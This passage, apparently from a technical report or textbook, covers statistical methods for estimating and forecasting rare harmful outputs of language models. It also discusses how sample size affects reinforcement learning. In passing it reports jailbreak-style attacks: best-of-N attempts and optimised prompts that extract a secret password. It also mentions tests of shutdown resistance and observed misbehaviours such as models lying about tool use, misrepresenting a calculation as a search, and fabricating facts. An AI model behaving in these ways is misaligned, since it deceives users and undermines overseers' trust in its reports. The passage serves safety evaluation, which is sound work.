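Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to measure how often a model responds harmfully to a given prompt. They applied it to the five open models and 313 harmful requests from their 10,000-sample experiment, so they could compare the results with the rates found there. For each model, they made a set of altered versions that were more likely to give harmful responses.

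A stronger alteration produces more harmful responses, but it also moves the model further from the original and makes the weights more uneven. To balance these effects, the researchers used a form of the cross-entropy method. They drew responses from randomly chosen altered versions, weighted the harmful ones, and chose the version that made those responses most probable. They made this choice using a tenth of the requests, then used the chosen version for all of them. It gave more accurate estimates than versions altered more or less strongly.

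With 500 to 1,000 samples per request, the method's estimates mostly agreed with the rates from 10,000 plain samples, so it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also measured flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless but leading questions at least as well as plain sampling did. The advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer than invented facts.

The comparison is weakest for the rarest responses. Even 10,000 plain samples often miss a response with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the researchers left out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful response. Some of their estimates are far smaller, including one of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4, which nobody could check by plain sampling. That estimate would be much too low if the altered model had failed to produce a more common kind of harmful response.

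The estimates did help find risky wordings. The researchers had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to get around refusals, and the estimated probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude. They then took the riskiest wording of each of 100 requests and drew 100 ordinary samples for each wording. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 61% of these wordings, compared with 11% of the originals.

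A judge's false alarms can also badly distort the estimate. In the earlier example, the original model nearly always refuses and the altered one refuses about half the time. A refusal therefore has a weight of about 2, while a harmful response has a weight of only 1/500. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal among 500 draws, the estimate rises by 2/500, or 0.004, which is four times the true rate. For this reason, a person should read the flagged responses with the largest weights.

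### Using only the original model

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often rare responses occur without using altered models. The method starts many responses at once and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it copies unfinished responses that seem likely to turn out harmful, drops some of the others, and adjusts the responses' weights to compensate.

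Suppose 2 of 100 unfinished responses look risky. The method might continue 50 copies of the risky ones, with a total weight of 0.02, and 50 of the rest, with a total weight of 0.98. The estimate is the total weight of the finished responses that are harmful. It is correct on average even if the method's risk predictions are wrong, although the method then saves few or no samples. The method predicts risk early on from the model's internal state, so it doesn't work on closed models.

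They compared it with the method of Angell and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 draws per run. The table shows the estimates averaged over five runs.

| Kind of request | 10,000 plain samples | Altered model | Weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 2.23% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 3.19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.31% |

The weighted ensemble was more accurate than the altered model in all three cases, with errors of 14%, 16% and 26% against 31%, 44% and 129%. Plain sampling would have been competitive with the ensemble, since the average of five plain runs of the same size would typically be off by about 9%, 7% and 28%. The altered model produced harmful responses in only 0.4% to 2.3% of draws, about as rarely as the original, so it was a poor choice, and its errors don't show how well a good altered model would do.

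The weighted ensemble did help with a much rarer event, a toxic continuation that a small story-writing model produced about once in 80,000 responses. The best version of the method needed about half as many draws as plain sampling for the same accuracy. But with 14,336 draws, the typical error of a single run was still larger than the rate itself.

Liu and colleagues also showed that an altered model can miss failures it wasn't built to produce. For another story prompt, the altered model's estimate of the toxicity rate was within about 3% of the reference. They then lowered the threshold for toxicity and recalculated the estimates from the same draws. The lower threshold raised the true rate from about 4 to 29 in 100,000, but the altered model's estimate was now 58% too low, because the model had concentrated on the most toxic stories and rarely produced the milder ones that now counted.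 The weighted ensemble's estimates were off by 1% to 14%, depending on the version.

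## Can a small test forecast failures at deployment scale?

Developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts, but users may then send it billions a day. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) that events nobody saw during development are then likely to become prominent. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a chatbot that is likely to comply with a harmful request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would have only a 1% chance of including such a prompt, while ten billion user prompts would include about a hundred.

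A small test can't show failures that appear only at deployment scale, but a tester may be able to forecast them by extrapolating from the prompts that came closest to failing. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares this to predicting how cold a lake is deep down from the trend in temperatures measured at several shallow depths.

### Extending a line

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make such a forecast from n test prompts for a deployment with N prompts:

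1. Estimate the failure probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. For each of the ten highest scores, record the share of test prompts that score at least as high. With 1,000 prompts, this is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth highest.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of these shares, plotted against the scores.
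5. Extend the line to a share of 1/N and convert the score at that point back to a probability. This is the forecast for the riskiest of the N prompts.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the riskiest fails once in 1,000 responses and the tenth riskiest once in 10,000. For simplicity, we draw the line through only these two points. The base-10 logarithm of p is −4 for one prompt in 100 and −3 for one in 1,000, so its magnitude shrinks by a quarter. On a straight line, it shrinks by the same proportion with every further tenfold increase in prompts.

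| Number of prompts | Logarithm of the highest p | Highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.27 | 5.4% |

The forecast depends on very few prompts. If the riskiest test prompt failed 0.2% of the time instead of 0.1%, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would rise from 2.1% to 5.9%, and at 0.05% it would fall to 0.6%. Fitting the line to ten points makes the forecast steadier, but Jones and colleagues warn that it is still sensitive to which prompts are in the test.

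### Why the tail might be straight

The method relies on extreme value theory, the study of the largest of many random values. Its central theorem states that, under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three shapes as the number of values grows. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the chance of exceeding x is

1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)),

where μ and β set its position and width. For large x this is almost exactly e^(−(x − μ)/β), and the logarithm of that is a straight line in x.

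Jones and colleagues use an analogy with training to argue that the scores of a model's prompts belong to the Gumbel family, something the theorem doesn't show. In training, a model's loss falls along a roughly straight line when loss and computing power are both plotted on logarithmic scales. Taking the worst of more and more prompts is a bit like optimising for longer, so they expect a similar line.

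Even within the Gumbel family, the tail may be only roughly straight. The maximum of many values from a normal distribution approaches a Gumbel, but the normal tail bends. One value in 100 is more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and one in 1,000 is more than 3.09 above it. A line through these points puts the one-in-100,000 value at 4.62, but the true value is 4.26. This overestimate grows as the tester extends the line further.

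### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities.

The worst-query risk is the highest failure probability among the N prompts, as in the table. It matters most if someone can find that prompt and repeat it.

The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a chosen threshold. To find it, the tester starts from the threshold and reads the share off the line. In the example, about one prompt in 6.6 million would fail more than 10% of the time.

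The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each of the N prompts once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N).

To forecast the aggregate risk, the tester simulates deployments, drawing ordinary prompts from the test results and rare ones from the extended line. This risk can be high even if no single prompt is very risky. In the example, the riskiest 1% of prompts alone would give about a 42% chance of at least one failure among 100,000 responses, although the worst prompt fails only about 2% of the time.

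### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For two Claude models and their base versions, they used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the true maximum. In most experiments, a failure meant producing one particular harmful sentence. They could calculate that sentence's probability from the token probabilities without sampling, but the result excludes every other wording of the same information.

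The forecast of the worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal baseline, a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were off by less than one order of magnitude, the others must have been off by more than three on average. However, the probabilities were usually tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms.

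The size of the test mattered a lot, as the average errors in orders of magnitude show:

| Test prompts | Line, 10,000 deployed | Line, 50,000 deployed | Log-normal, 10,000 deployed | Log-normal, 50,000 deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.15 | 2.20 | 2.10 | 2.25 |
| 200 | 1.80 | 1.82 | 2.10 | 2.26 |
| 500 | 1.41 | 1.71 | 2.10 | 2.23 |
| 1,000 | 1.29 | 1.37 | 2.03 | 2.26 |

With 100 test prompts, the line was no better than the baseline. The ten highest scores are then the top tenth of all prompts, which is not really the extreme tail. But Anthropic reports that 86% of the forecasts from 900 test prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

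The line had a clearer advantage on the other two measures. Its average error for the behaviour frequency was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, against 3.7 for the baseline. For the aggregate risk, forecast from 1,000 prompts, its error was 1.3, against 2.5 for the baseline. The researchers also tested multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as resisting shutdown, and varied the instructions that set the model's role. The line did better on individual questions, but the two methods were about equally good on averages over ten questions.

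A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku was closer to ordinary testing. The researchers drew 100 responses per prompt, or 500 if failures were scarce, and counted any response containing a key term as a failure. Their forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, whereas assuming that the worst test prompt would remain the worst gave errors of about a factor of three. The task was easier because it required prompts whose failures were common enough to appear in a few hundred samples. A prompt with no observed failures has no usable score, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

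Forecasting is also less useful when the probabilities have to be estimated by sampling. Drawing 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts takes as many samples as drawing one response to each of 100,000 prompts, and the second test would show directly whether a failure occurs at that scale. Forecasting is still worthwhile if the tester wants to predict failures across far more than 100,000 prompts or can estimate the probabilities with fewer samples. Jones and colleagues suggest reducing the number of samples by dropping safe-looking prompts early, since the forecast uses only the ten highest scores, or by using importance sampling.

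### Forecasting from the test distribution

Angell and colleagues took up the second suggestion and used their importance-sampling estimates to forecast the risk on unseen prompts. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose failure probability is at most τ, then

chance that at least one of N prompts exceeds τ = 1 − F(τ)^N.

Here F(τ)^N is the miss probability again, with prompts in place of samples.

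They split 7,725 reworded harmful requests at random, estimated F from 30% of them, and found that it predicted the worst cases well among the other 70%, which stood in for deployment. This was an easy test, because the deployment set was little more than twice as large as the test set. Each of the 309 original requests also had 25 rewordings, so nearly every request in the deployment set appeared in the test set with different wording. Another limitation is that if the tester takes F directly from the test results, the formula gives zero risk for any threshold above the highest value in the test. Estimating the risk above that value requires an assumption about the shape of the tail, such as that it follows a straight line.

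### More attempts at the same prompts

Risk also grows when people repeat the same requests. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast the share of a fixed list of prompts that will produce at least one harmful response in k attempts. They assume that the prompts' failure probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β. The number of failures per prompt then follows a beta-binomial distribution, and averaging the miss probability (1 − p)^k over all prompts gives, for large k,

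share with at least one failure ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × k^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A small α means that many prompts have failure probabilities close to zero, so the share rises slowly.

The most accurate version of the forecast starts with the share of prompts that had no failure in a test of 100 attempts each. It multiplies that share by (100/k)^α to predict the share that will still have no failure after k attempts.

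A test of this forecasting method used 159 harmful requests and 12 combinations of attack method, model and judge. Based on 100 attempts per prompt, the forecasts for 1,000 attempts were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 points for a plug-in estimate from the observed failure rates. The plug-in estimate is too low because it assigns zero probability of failure to any prompt with no failures in 100 attempts.

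The beta distribution has the opposite flaw. With it, every prompt has some chance of failing, so the forecast approaches 100% as k grows. But some prompts may never fail, for instance because a filter always blocks them.

Suppose that 30% of prompts never fail and another 10% can fail but don't in 100 attempts. If the average failure probability is 12.5%, a beta distribution with α = 0.2 and β = 1.4 matches both that average and the 40% of prompts without a failure. Under that distribution, the share of prompts without a failure would fall to 25% after 1,000 attempts and 6% after a million, but the true share can't fall below 30%.

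Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a separate share π of prompts never fail, so the risk levels off at 1 − π. But π is hard to estimate, because a hundred attempts aren't enough to distinguish a prompt that never fails from one that fails once in 100,000, and the two lead to very different forecasts for a million attempts. The fitted values also apply only to the chosen prompts and to that combination of attack, model and judge.

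### When the riskiest prompts are missing from the test

All these forecasts assume that the test prompts resemble the ones users will send. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the line method's forecast is too low when the test misses a rare but especially effective kind of prompt. They told a model to keep a password secret, then sent it prompts that tried to extract it. An algorithm had optimised 0.32% of these prompts to be especially effective. At that rate, a test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of including none of the optimised ones, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of including at least one. If the test includes none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts.

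Schwarzer and Niekum found the same problem with real prompts that carried a toxicity label in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for a deployment of only 2,050 prompts.

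This is much worse than in the original study, where 34% of forecasts were underestimates. One likely reason is that Jones and colleagues generated their prompts for each question from a single set of instructions, so their test and deployment prompts were unusually alike. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that, when the tail is straight, fitting a line to ten points this way gives forecasts that are too high on average, which can partly hide the effect of missing prompts.

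Their remedy was to fine-tune the models, rather than change the forecasting method, so that the highest scores in a large set of prompts fell close to the line fitted to a small set. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password game and by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts, where they tried to change the model as little as possible. They tested the trained models only on new examples of the kinds of prompt used in training, so it is unclear whether the method helps with kinds nobody anticipated.

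The line method also assumes that deployment prompts are independent draws from a fixed distribution, but users may adapt. In the numerical example, the riskiest of 100,000 prompts causes a failure about 2% of the time, so it will probably do no harm if it is sent only once. If someone notices that it sometimes causes a failure and posts it online, 150 further attempts would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one more. Jones and colleagues did not study adaptive users or changes in the kinds of prompt people send. They suggest updating the forecasts during deployment, when developers can see what users are sending.

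### Forecasts checked after a release

OpenAI has compared forecasts with what happened after releases. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations between users and an existing model, removed the last reply, and had the next model write a new one. A judge model then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. This tests whether past prompts are a good guide to future ones, but it doesn't extrapolate to rarer events.

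OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models. The simulation's predictions were off by a median factor of 1.5. When a kind of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual test on difficult prompts.

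The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | Forecast | Observed | Previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast of how often this would happen was 21 times too low, and it wrongly predicted that the behaviour would become rarer.

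Across all 20 categories, the forecasts were no better than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. They were closer than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories where the rate of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. A developer doesn't know in advance which categories will change. The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but they had revised their simulation after the model's release, so the forecasts weren't strictly made in advance.

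The large errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how the model's tools behaved, and less from changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues checked this by having GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own deployment as well as from its predecessor's. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Old prompts were therefore a reasonable guide for successive versions of the same chatbot, though the researchers caution that this may not hold after a big change in what a model can do.

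Only the developer has access to recent private conversations with its model. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether outsiders could use public conversations instead. Although the public WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024, forecasts based on them were off by an average factor of 2.44 in the main study, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

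According to OpenAI, the simulation can't measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest importance sampling to estimate the rates of rarer failures. Importance sampling could still miss a failure that occurs only when people use an ability the previous model didn't have, because the old conversations may contain no prompts that call for that ability.

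## What happens when a model is trained on small groups of samples?

Developers train a model on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, by having it attempt each problem several times and reinforcing the successful attempts. If a kind of correct solution doesn't appear among those attempts, training can't reinforce it directly and may make it rarer.

GRPO, the training method described earlier, favours responses that beat the average of their group. The group size k is usually 8 or 16, according to *DRIFT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026). For problems with checkable answers, a program marks each response 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A response's advantage is its mark minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's marks. The advantage determines whether the update makes that response more or less likely, and how strongly.

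If two of eight responses are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right response then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58.

### Groups that produce no update

If all eight responses are right, every mark equals the average and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight are wrong. Either way, the group doesn't change the model, because there is no difference between the responses to reinforce. If m is the chance that one response is right, the chance of such a uniform group is

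m^k + (1 − m)^k.

*Where Groups Split* (2026) describes a problem that the model solves 5% of the time. In a group of eight, all the responses get the same mark 66% of the time, nearly always because every response is wrong. The same thing happens when failures are rare. If the checker marks only a dangerous dose as wrong, eight responses to the painkiller question are all marked right 85% of the time, and the update then does not make the dangerous dose rarer.

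Uniform groups are common. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, used records of a Llama model attempting 215,608 mathematics problems 64 times each. Groups drawn from these attempts were uniform 59% of the time with four samples, 43% with eight and 30% with 16. For 11.2% of the problems, all 64 attempts got the same mark. Bay and Yearick conclude that no number of samples would help with these problems. However, a problem with no success in 64 attempts could still have a success probability of up to 4.6%.

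They also prove that the size of an update is proportional to the standard deviation of the marks, so an evenly split group has the largest effect. On a problem the model solves half the time, a group of eight gives on average 93% of the update that a very large group would give. On a problem the model solves 5% of the time, a group of eight gives only 54%.

A common remedy is to discard uniform groups and replace them with new ones. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which presents an open model for mathematics and web search, did this with groups of 8 and 16. *sGPO* (2026) instead sets the group size k to about 1/m for each problem, so that a group contains one success on average. Hard problems then get larger groups, but about 37% of those groups would still contain no success. *DiffGate* (Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh, 2026) uses a stronger model to guide the update on failed responses, and gives that guidance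 the most weight when the whole group fails.

### Updates that miss a rare kind of solution

Training on a group with both right and wrong responses changes the model, but the group may not include every kind of correct solution. Suppose a model solves a geometry problem half the time, using algebra in 45% of responses and a symmetry argument in 5%. The probability of a correct response, m, is then 0.5, and the probability of the rare kind, t, is 0.05.

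Plyusov and colleagues derive the chance that a group produces an update without containing the rare kind. The chance that the rare kind is missing is (1 − t)^k, as before. This includes two cases with no update. All the responses may be correct but of other kinds, which has probability (m − t)^k, or they may all be wrong, which has probability (1 − m)^k. Subtracting both gives

chance of an update that misses the rare kind = (1 − t)^k − (m − t)^k − (1 − m)^k.

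For two samples, this is 0.9025 − 0.2025 − 0.25 = 0.45.

| Samples k | Group produces an update | Rare kind is missing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| 4 | 87.5% | 81% | 71% |
| 8 | 99% | 66% | 66% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 44% | 44% |
| 32 | over 99.9% | 19% | 19% |

The risk of an update that misses the rare kind first rises with group size, because larger groups are more likely to produce an update. It peaks at 72% with five samples. Nearly every group of eight produces an update, so beyond that size, adding samples mainly makes the rare kind more likely to appear. For rarer kinds, the peak is higher and occurs at a larger group size. If t is 0.005, the risk peaks at 95% with eight samples and is still 85% with 32.

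Very small groups therefore carry less risk only because they often leave the model unchanged. Among groups of two that do update the model, 90% miss the symmetry argument, and this share falls steadily as k grows. A developer who replaces every uniform group should expect the smallest groups to carry the highest risk per update.

### How a correct solution becomes rarer

All the probabilities must add up to one, so a response can become less probable even if no group ever marks it wrong. Suppose a group contains the algebraic solution and some wrong answers, and the update doubles the weight of the algebraic solution and halves the weight of the wrong answers. The symmetry argument didn't appear in the group, so its weight stays the same. The new weights add up to 1.20, and dividing each one by this total gives the new probabilities, which makes the symmetry argument less probable than before.

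| Response | Probability before | New weight | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Symmetry argument | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Wrong answer | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The model now solves the problem 79% of the time instead of 50%, but it uses the symmetry argument less often.

On hard problems, the rare solution can instead become more likely. If algebra starts at a probability of 0.15 and wrong answers at 0.80, the same update raises the symmetry argument from 0.05 to 0.067, because the wrong answers lose more weight than algebra gains. The rare solution is therefore most at risk on problems the model already solves fairly often.

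Plyusov and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simplified model from Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*. Each possible response has its own adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score. An update changes the score in proportion to

p × (R − S),

where p is the response's probability and R is 1 for a correct response in the group, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for one that wasn't drawn. S is the total probability of the correct responses drawn minus that of the wrong ones drawn. When S is positive, the scores of all undrawn responses fall, which adds to the loss from rescaling.

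Liu and colleagues showed that, in this model, the total probability of correct responses can fall only because of unsampled responses, and that the effect of these responses shrinks as k grows. Plyusov and colleagues later showed that unsampled correct responses can lose probability even while the total rises.

Larger groups don't necessarily solve this. If algebra has a probability of 0.75 and the symmetry argument 0.05, algebra appears fifteen times as often and its score rises fifteen times as fast. With plain gradient steps, the symmetry argument would become rarer even with an infinitely large group.

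### The simulation

To see how these effects add up over many updates, Plyusov and colleagues simulated a model with 128,000 possible responses, 10,000 of them correct. The correct responses started with a total probability of about 63%, and nearly all were equally likely, at about 1 in 16,000 each. The simulation ran for 1,000 steps with group sizes from 2 to 131,072.

The total probability of correct responses rose at every group size. The researchers also added up the probability lost by correct responses that became rarer. With small groups, these losses were limited, but the total probability of correct responses grew slowly. With intermediate groups, it grew quickly, and nearly all of it ended up on a small subset of the correct responses. Only groups of 131,072 samples avoided nearly all losses. That is more samples than there are possible responses, so the result is weak evidence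 of what a real developer could achieve by enlarging the groups.

In an earlier simulation, Liu and colleagues used a tenth of the learning rate (the size of each step) and found that larger groups gave faster and steadier progress. Plyusov and colleagues saw the same concentration at that lower rate, but over 50,000 steps.

### Group size in real training

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with five group sizes. The table shows its average chance, across six mathematics tests, of answering correctly in one attempt (pass@1) and in at least one of 256 attempts (pass@256).

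| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| Groups of 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| Groups of 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| Groups of 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| Groups of 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| Groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |

Larger groups gave steadily better single answers, but pass@256 was lowest with groups of eight, where it fell below its level before training. The researchers also tracked 1,263 correct responses that the original model had been unlikely to give. Training with groups of eight made the tokens in these responses about half as probable on average, while training with groups of two made them about 17% less probable.

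This fits the theory, but the evidence is limited. There is one result per group size, and two of the six tests have only 30 problems each. On one of them, AIME 2024, the difference in pass@256 between groups of two and eight is about six problems. The study's significance tests compared training with and without the reweighting described below. They accounted for random variation in the model's responses, but not in the training itself.

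The dip also does not always occur. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a smaller Qwen model with a different method, and pass@32 rose from 73.2% with groups of four to 73.9% with eight and 75.1% with 16. That method keeps only mixed groups, so every group it keeps produces an update. The chance of missing a rare solution should therefore fall steadily as groups grow, with no dip.

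Much larger groups can help a model that has stopped improving. Liu and colleagues started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained for 3,000 steps with groups of 16. Another 134 hours of the same training raised its mathematics score from 61.7 to 62.0, while 123 hours with groups of 512 raised it to 62.9. The share of samples in mixed groups rose from 41% to 62%. The run with groups of 512 also used fewer prompts per step and a higher learning rate, so group size may not explain the whole difference.

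### Giving less weight to easy problems

Plyusov and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no extra samples. They multiply every advantage in a group by

(1 − share of correct responses)^γ,

where γ is usually 0.5. A group with one correct response in eight keeps 94% of its effect, while a group with seven keeps only 35%. This weakens the updates on problems the model already solves often, where rare solutions have the most to lose.

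With GRPO and groups of eight, reweighting raised pass@256 from 64.1% to 70.3% and pass@1 from 37.3% to 38.6%. The new pass@256 matched that of groups of 32 with a quarter of the samples, and was about the same as the model's pass@256 before training. Across three models and three training methods, reweighting raised pass@256 by an average of 3.9 percentage points, although one gain was only 0.3. The researchers tried three values of γ for each combination of model and method, which gives reweighting a slight advantage in the comparison.

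Much of the improvement may come from making smaller updates. Lowering the learning rate by about as much as reweighting shrinks the average update raised pass@256 to 69.2%, five of the six points gained by reweighting. Two other remedies did better on pass@256 but worse on pass@1. A penalty for moving away from the original model gave 72.0% on pass@256 and 37.2% on pass@1, and differential smoothing gave 73.8% and 37.7%.

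### What the simplified model leaves out

The formula describes one update on one prompt, but training usually returns to each prompt several times. In these experiments, training could use a prompt up to ten times. If the probability of the symmetry argument stays at 0.05, ten groups of eight samples have a 98% chance of including it at least once. A single miss therefore doesn't decide the outcome, which depends on how much probability the rare solution loses before it appears and gains when it does.

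The theory also can't explain every loss of pass@k. Plyusov and colleagues trained a tiny model on mazes with only one correct path each, so there was no rarer correct solution to miss. The model's chance of finding the path at least once in many attempts still often fell early in training. Reweighting also helped here, raising the final pass@256 from 73.4% to 84.0% with groups of eight. Some of reweighting's benefit must therefore come from how training on some prompts affects the model's success on others.

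All of a real model's responses depend on the same parameters, rather than each having its own score, so reinforcing one response can raise or lower the probability of another that was never sampled. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, measured this effect among correct solutions to mathematics problems. Reinforcing one solution tended to raise the probability of others that used the same method, but it had little effect on the probability of solutions that used a different method, or lowered it. Reinforcing one algebraic solution may therefore make an unsampled algebraic solution more likely, but not one that uses symmetry.

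One remedy is to make sure that different methods appear in training. Another model suggests four methods for each problem, the trained model tries each one, and an extra term in the training objective keeps any one method from growing much faster than the rest. With 16 samples per problem, Qwen3-4B reached 56.7% accuracy on AIME 2026 when trained this way, compared with 43.3% with GRPO. Accuracy was also 43.3% with the suggested methods but no balancing term, so having the rarer methods appear in the sample wasn't enough.

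## How many samples are enough, and when can sampling stop?

Another sample is worth drawing if it saves more than it costs, on average. Suppose each sample costs c, including the judge's work, and overlooking a failure with probability p costs L. The expected total cost of k samples is

ck + L(1 − p)^k.

One more sample makes a difference only if the first k all miss the failure and the next one finds it, which has probability p(1 − p)^k. The tester should therefore continue as long as L × p(1 − p)^k is greater than c. Solving for k gives the best number of samples:

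k = ln(Lp/c) / −ln(1 − p), rounded up.

With p = 0.05 and L = 10,000c, this is 6.215 / 0.0513 = 121.2, so the tester should draw 122 samples. They cost 122c, and the remaining 0.19% chance of a miss adds an expected loss of 19c, for a total of 141c. Stopping at 59 samples, enough to bring the chance of a miss below 5%, would raise the total to 544c.

The best k rises slowly with the loss, since a loss ten times as large adds only 45 samples. It rises faster as the failure becomes rarer, reaching 263 samples at p = 0.02. But if p is below 1 in 10,000, the best k is zero, because even the first sample would cost more than it saves on average.

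The pharmacy chain in the earlier example would lose £1 million by overlooking the dangerous dose (p = 0.02) and £1,000 by overlooking the referrals (p = 0.25). If each sample costs £1, the chain should draw 491 samples to look for the dangerous dose, but 20 would be enough for the referrals.

### When p is unknown

A tester who has to guess p should guess low. Suppose L is 10,000c and the tester draws 122 samples because they believe p is 0.05. If p is really 0.02, the expected total cost is about 970c, compared with 312c under the best plan. If the tester instead believes p is 0.02 and draws 263 samples when p is really 0.05, the expected total cost is 263c, compared with 141c under the best plan.

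The tester can also average the miss probability over a prior for p. If every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average of (1 − p)^k is 1/(k + 1), and the total cost is lowest at 99 samples. With the earlier prior for a model that probably fails about 1% of the time, the total cost is lowest at 896 samples.

These figures keep the loss fixed, but for a product with many users, missing a more common failure does more harm. In the last column of the table, the loss is therefore proportional to p and equals 10,000c at p = 0.05.

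| Belief about p | Best k if the loss is fixed | Best k if the loss is proportional to p |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.05 | 122 | 122 |
| Any value from 0 to 1 equally likely | 99 | 72 |
| Average of 1% (beta distribution with parameters 1 and 99) | 896 | 241 |

All these plans fix k in advance, but a tester who draws one sample at a time can stop as soon as the failure appears. If they knew the failure had a probability of 0.05 per sample, they should continue until they saw it, which would take 20 samples on average.

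Usually the tester doesn't know whether the failure exists. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a chatbot has a defect that shows up in 5% of responses, and otherwise it has none. With L = 10,000c, another sample is worthwhile as long as the probability of a defect is above 0.2%. Each clean sample lowers that probability, and after 79 it falls below 0.2%, so the tester should stop.

### The case for very few samples

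When decisions are frequent and mistakes do little harm, a single sample can be the best choice. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) makes this argument about human decisions. Psychologists had found that people often seem to decide by imagining only one or a few possibilities. For example, when people guess how long a cake will bake, their guesses vary about as much as real baking times do, instead of clustering around the best single guess.

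In the simplest version of their model, a person chooses between two actions by imagining k outcomes and taking the action that is right in most of them. A right choice earns a point and a wrong one loses a point. The model makes three further assumptions:

- Time is the only cost of a sample.
- The samples are independent and have the correct probabilities.
- The chance that a given action is right is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

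Under these assumptions, a person who guesses without imagining anything is right 50% of the time. One sample raises this to 67%, three raise it to 70%, and infinitely many would raise it only to 75%. The second and third samples add little accuracy and take time that the person could spend on other decisions. Vul and colleagues calculate that taking one sample earns the most points per hour if acting takes less than about ten times as long as imagining an outcome. They reach similar conclusions for choices among up to 32 options and for people who can stop sampling early.

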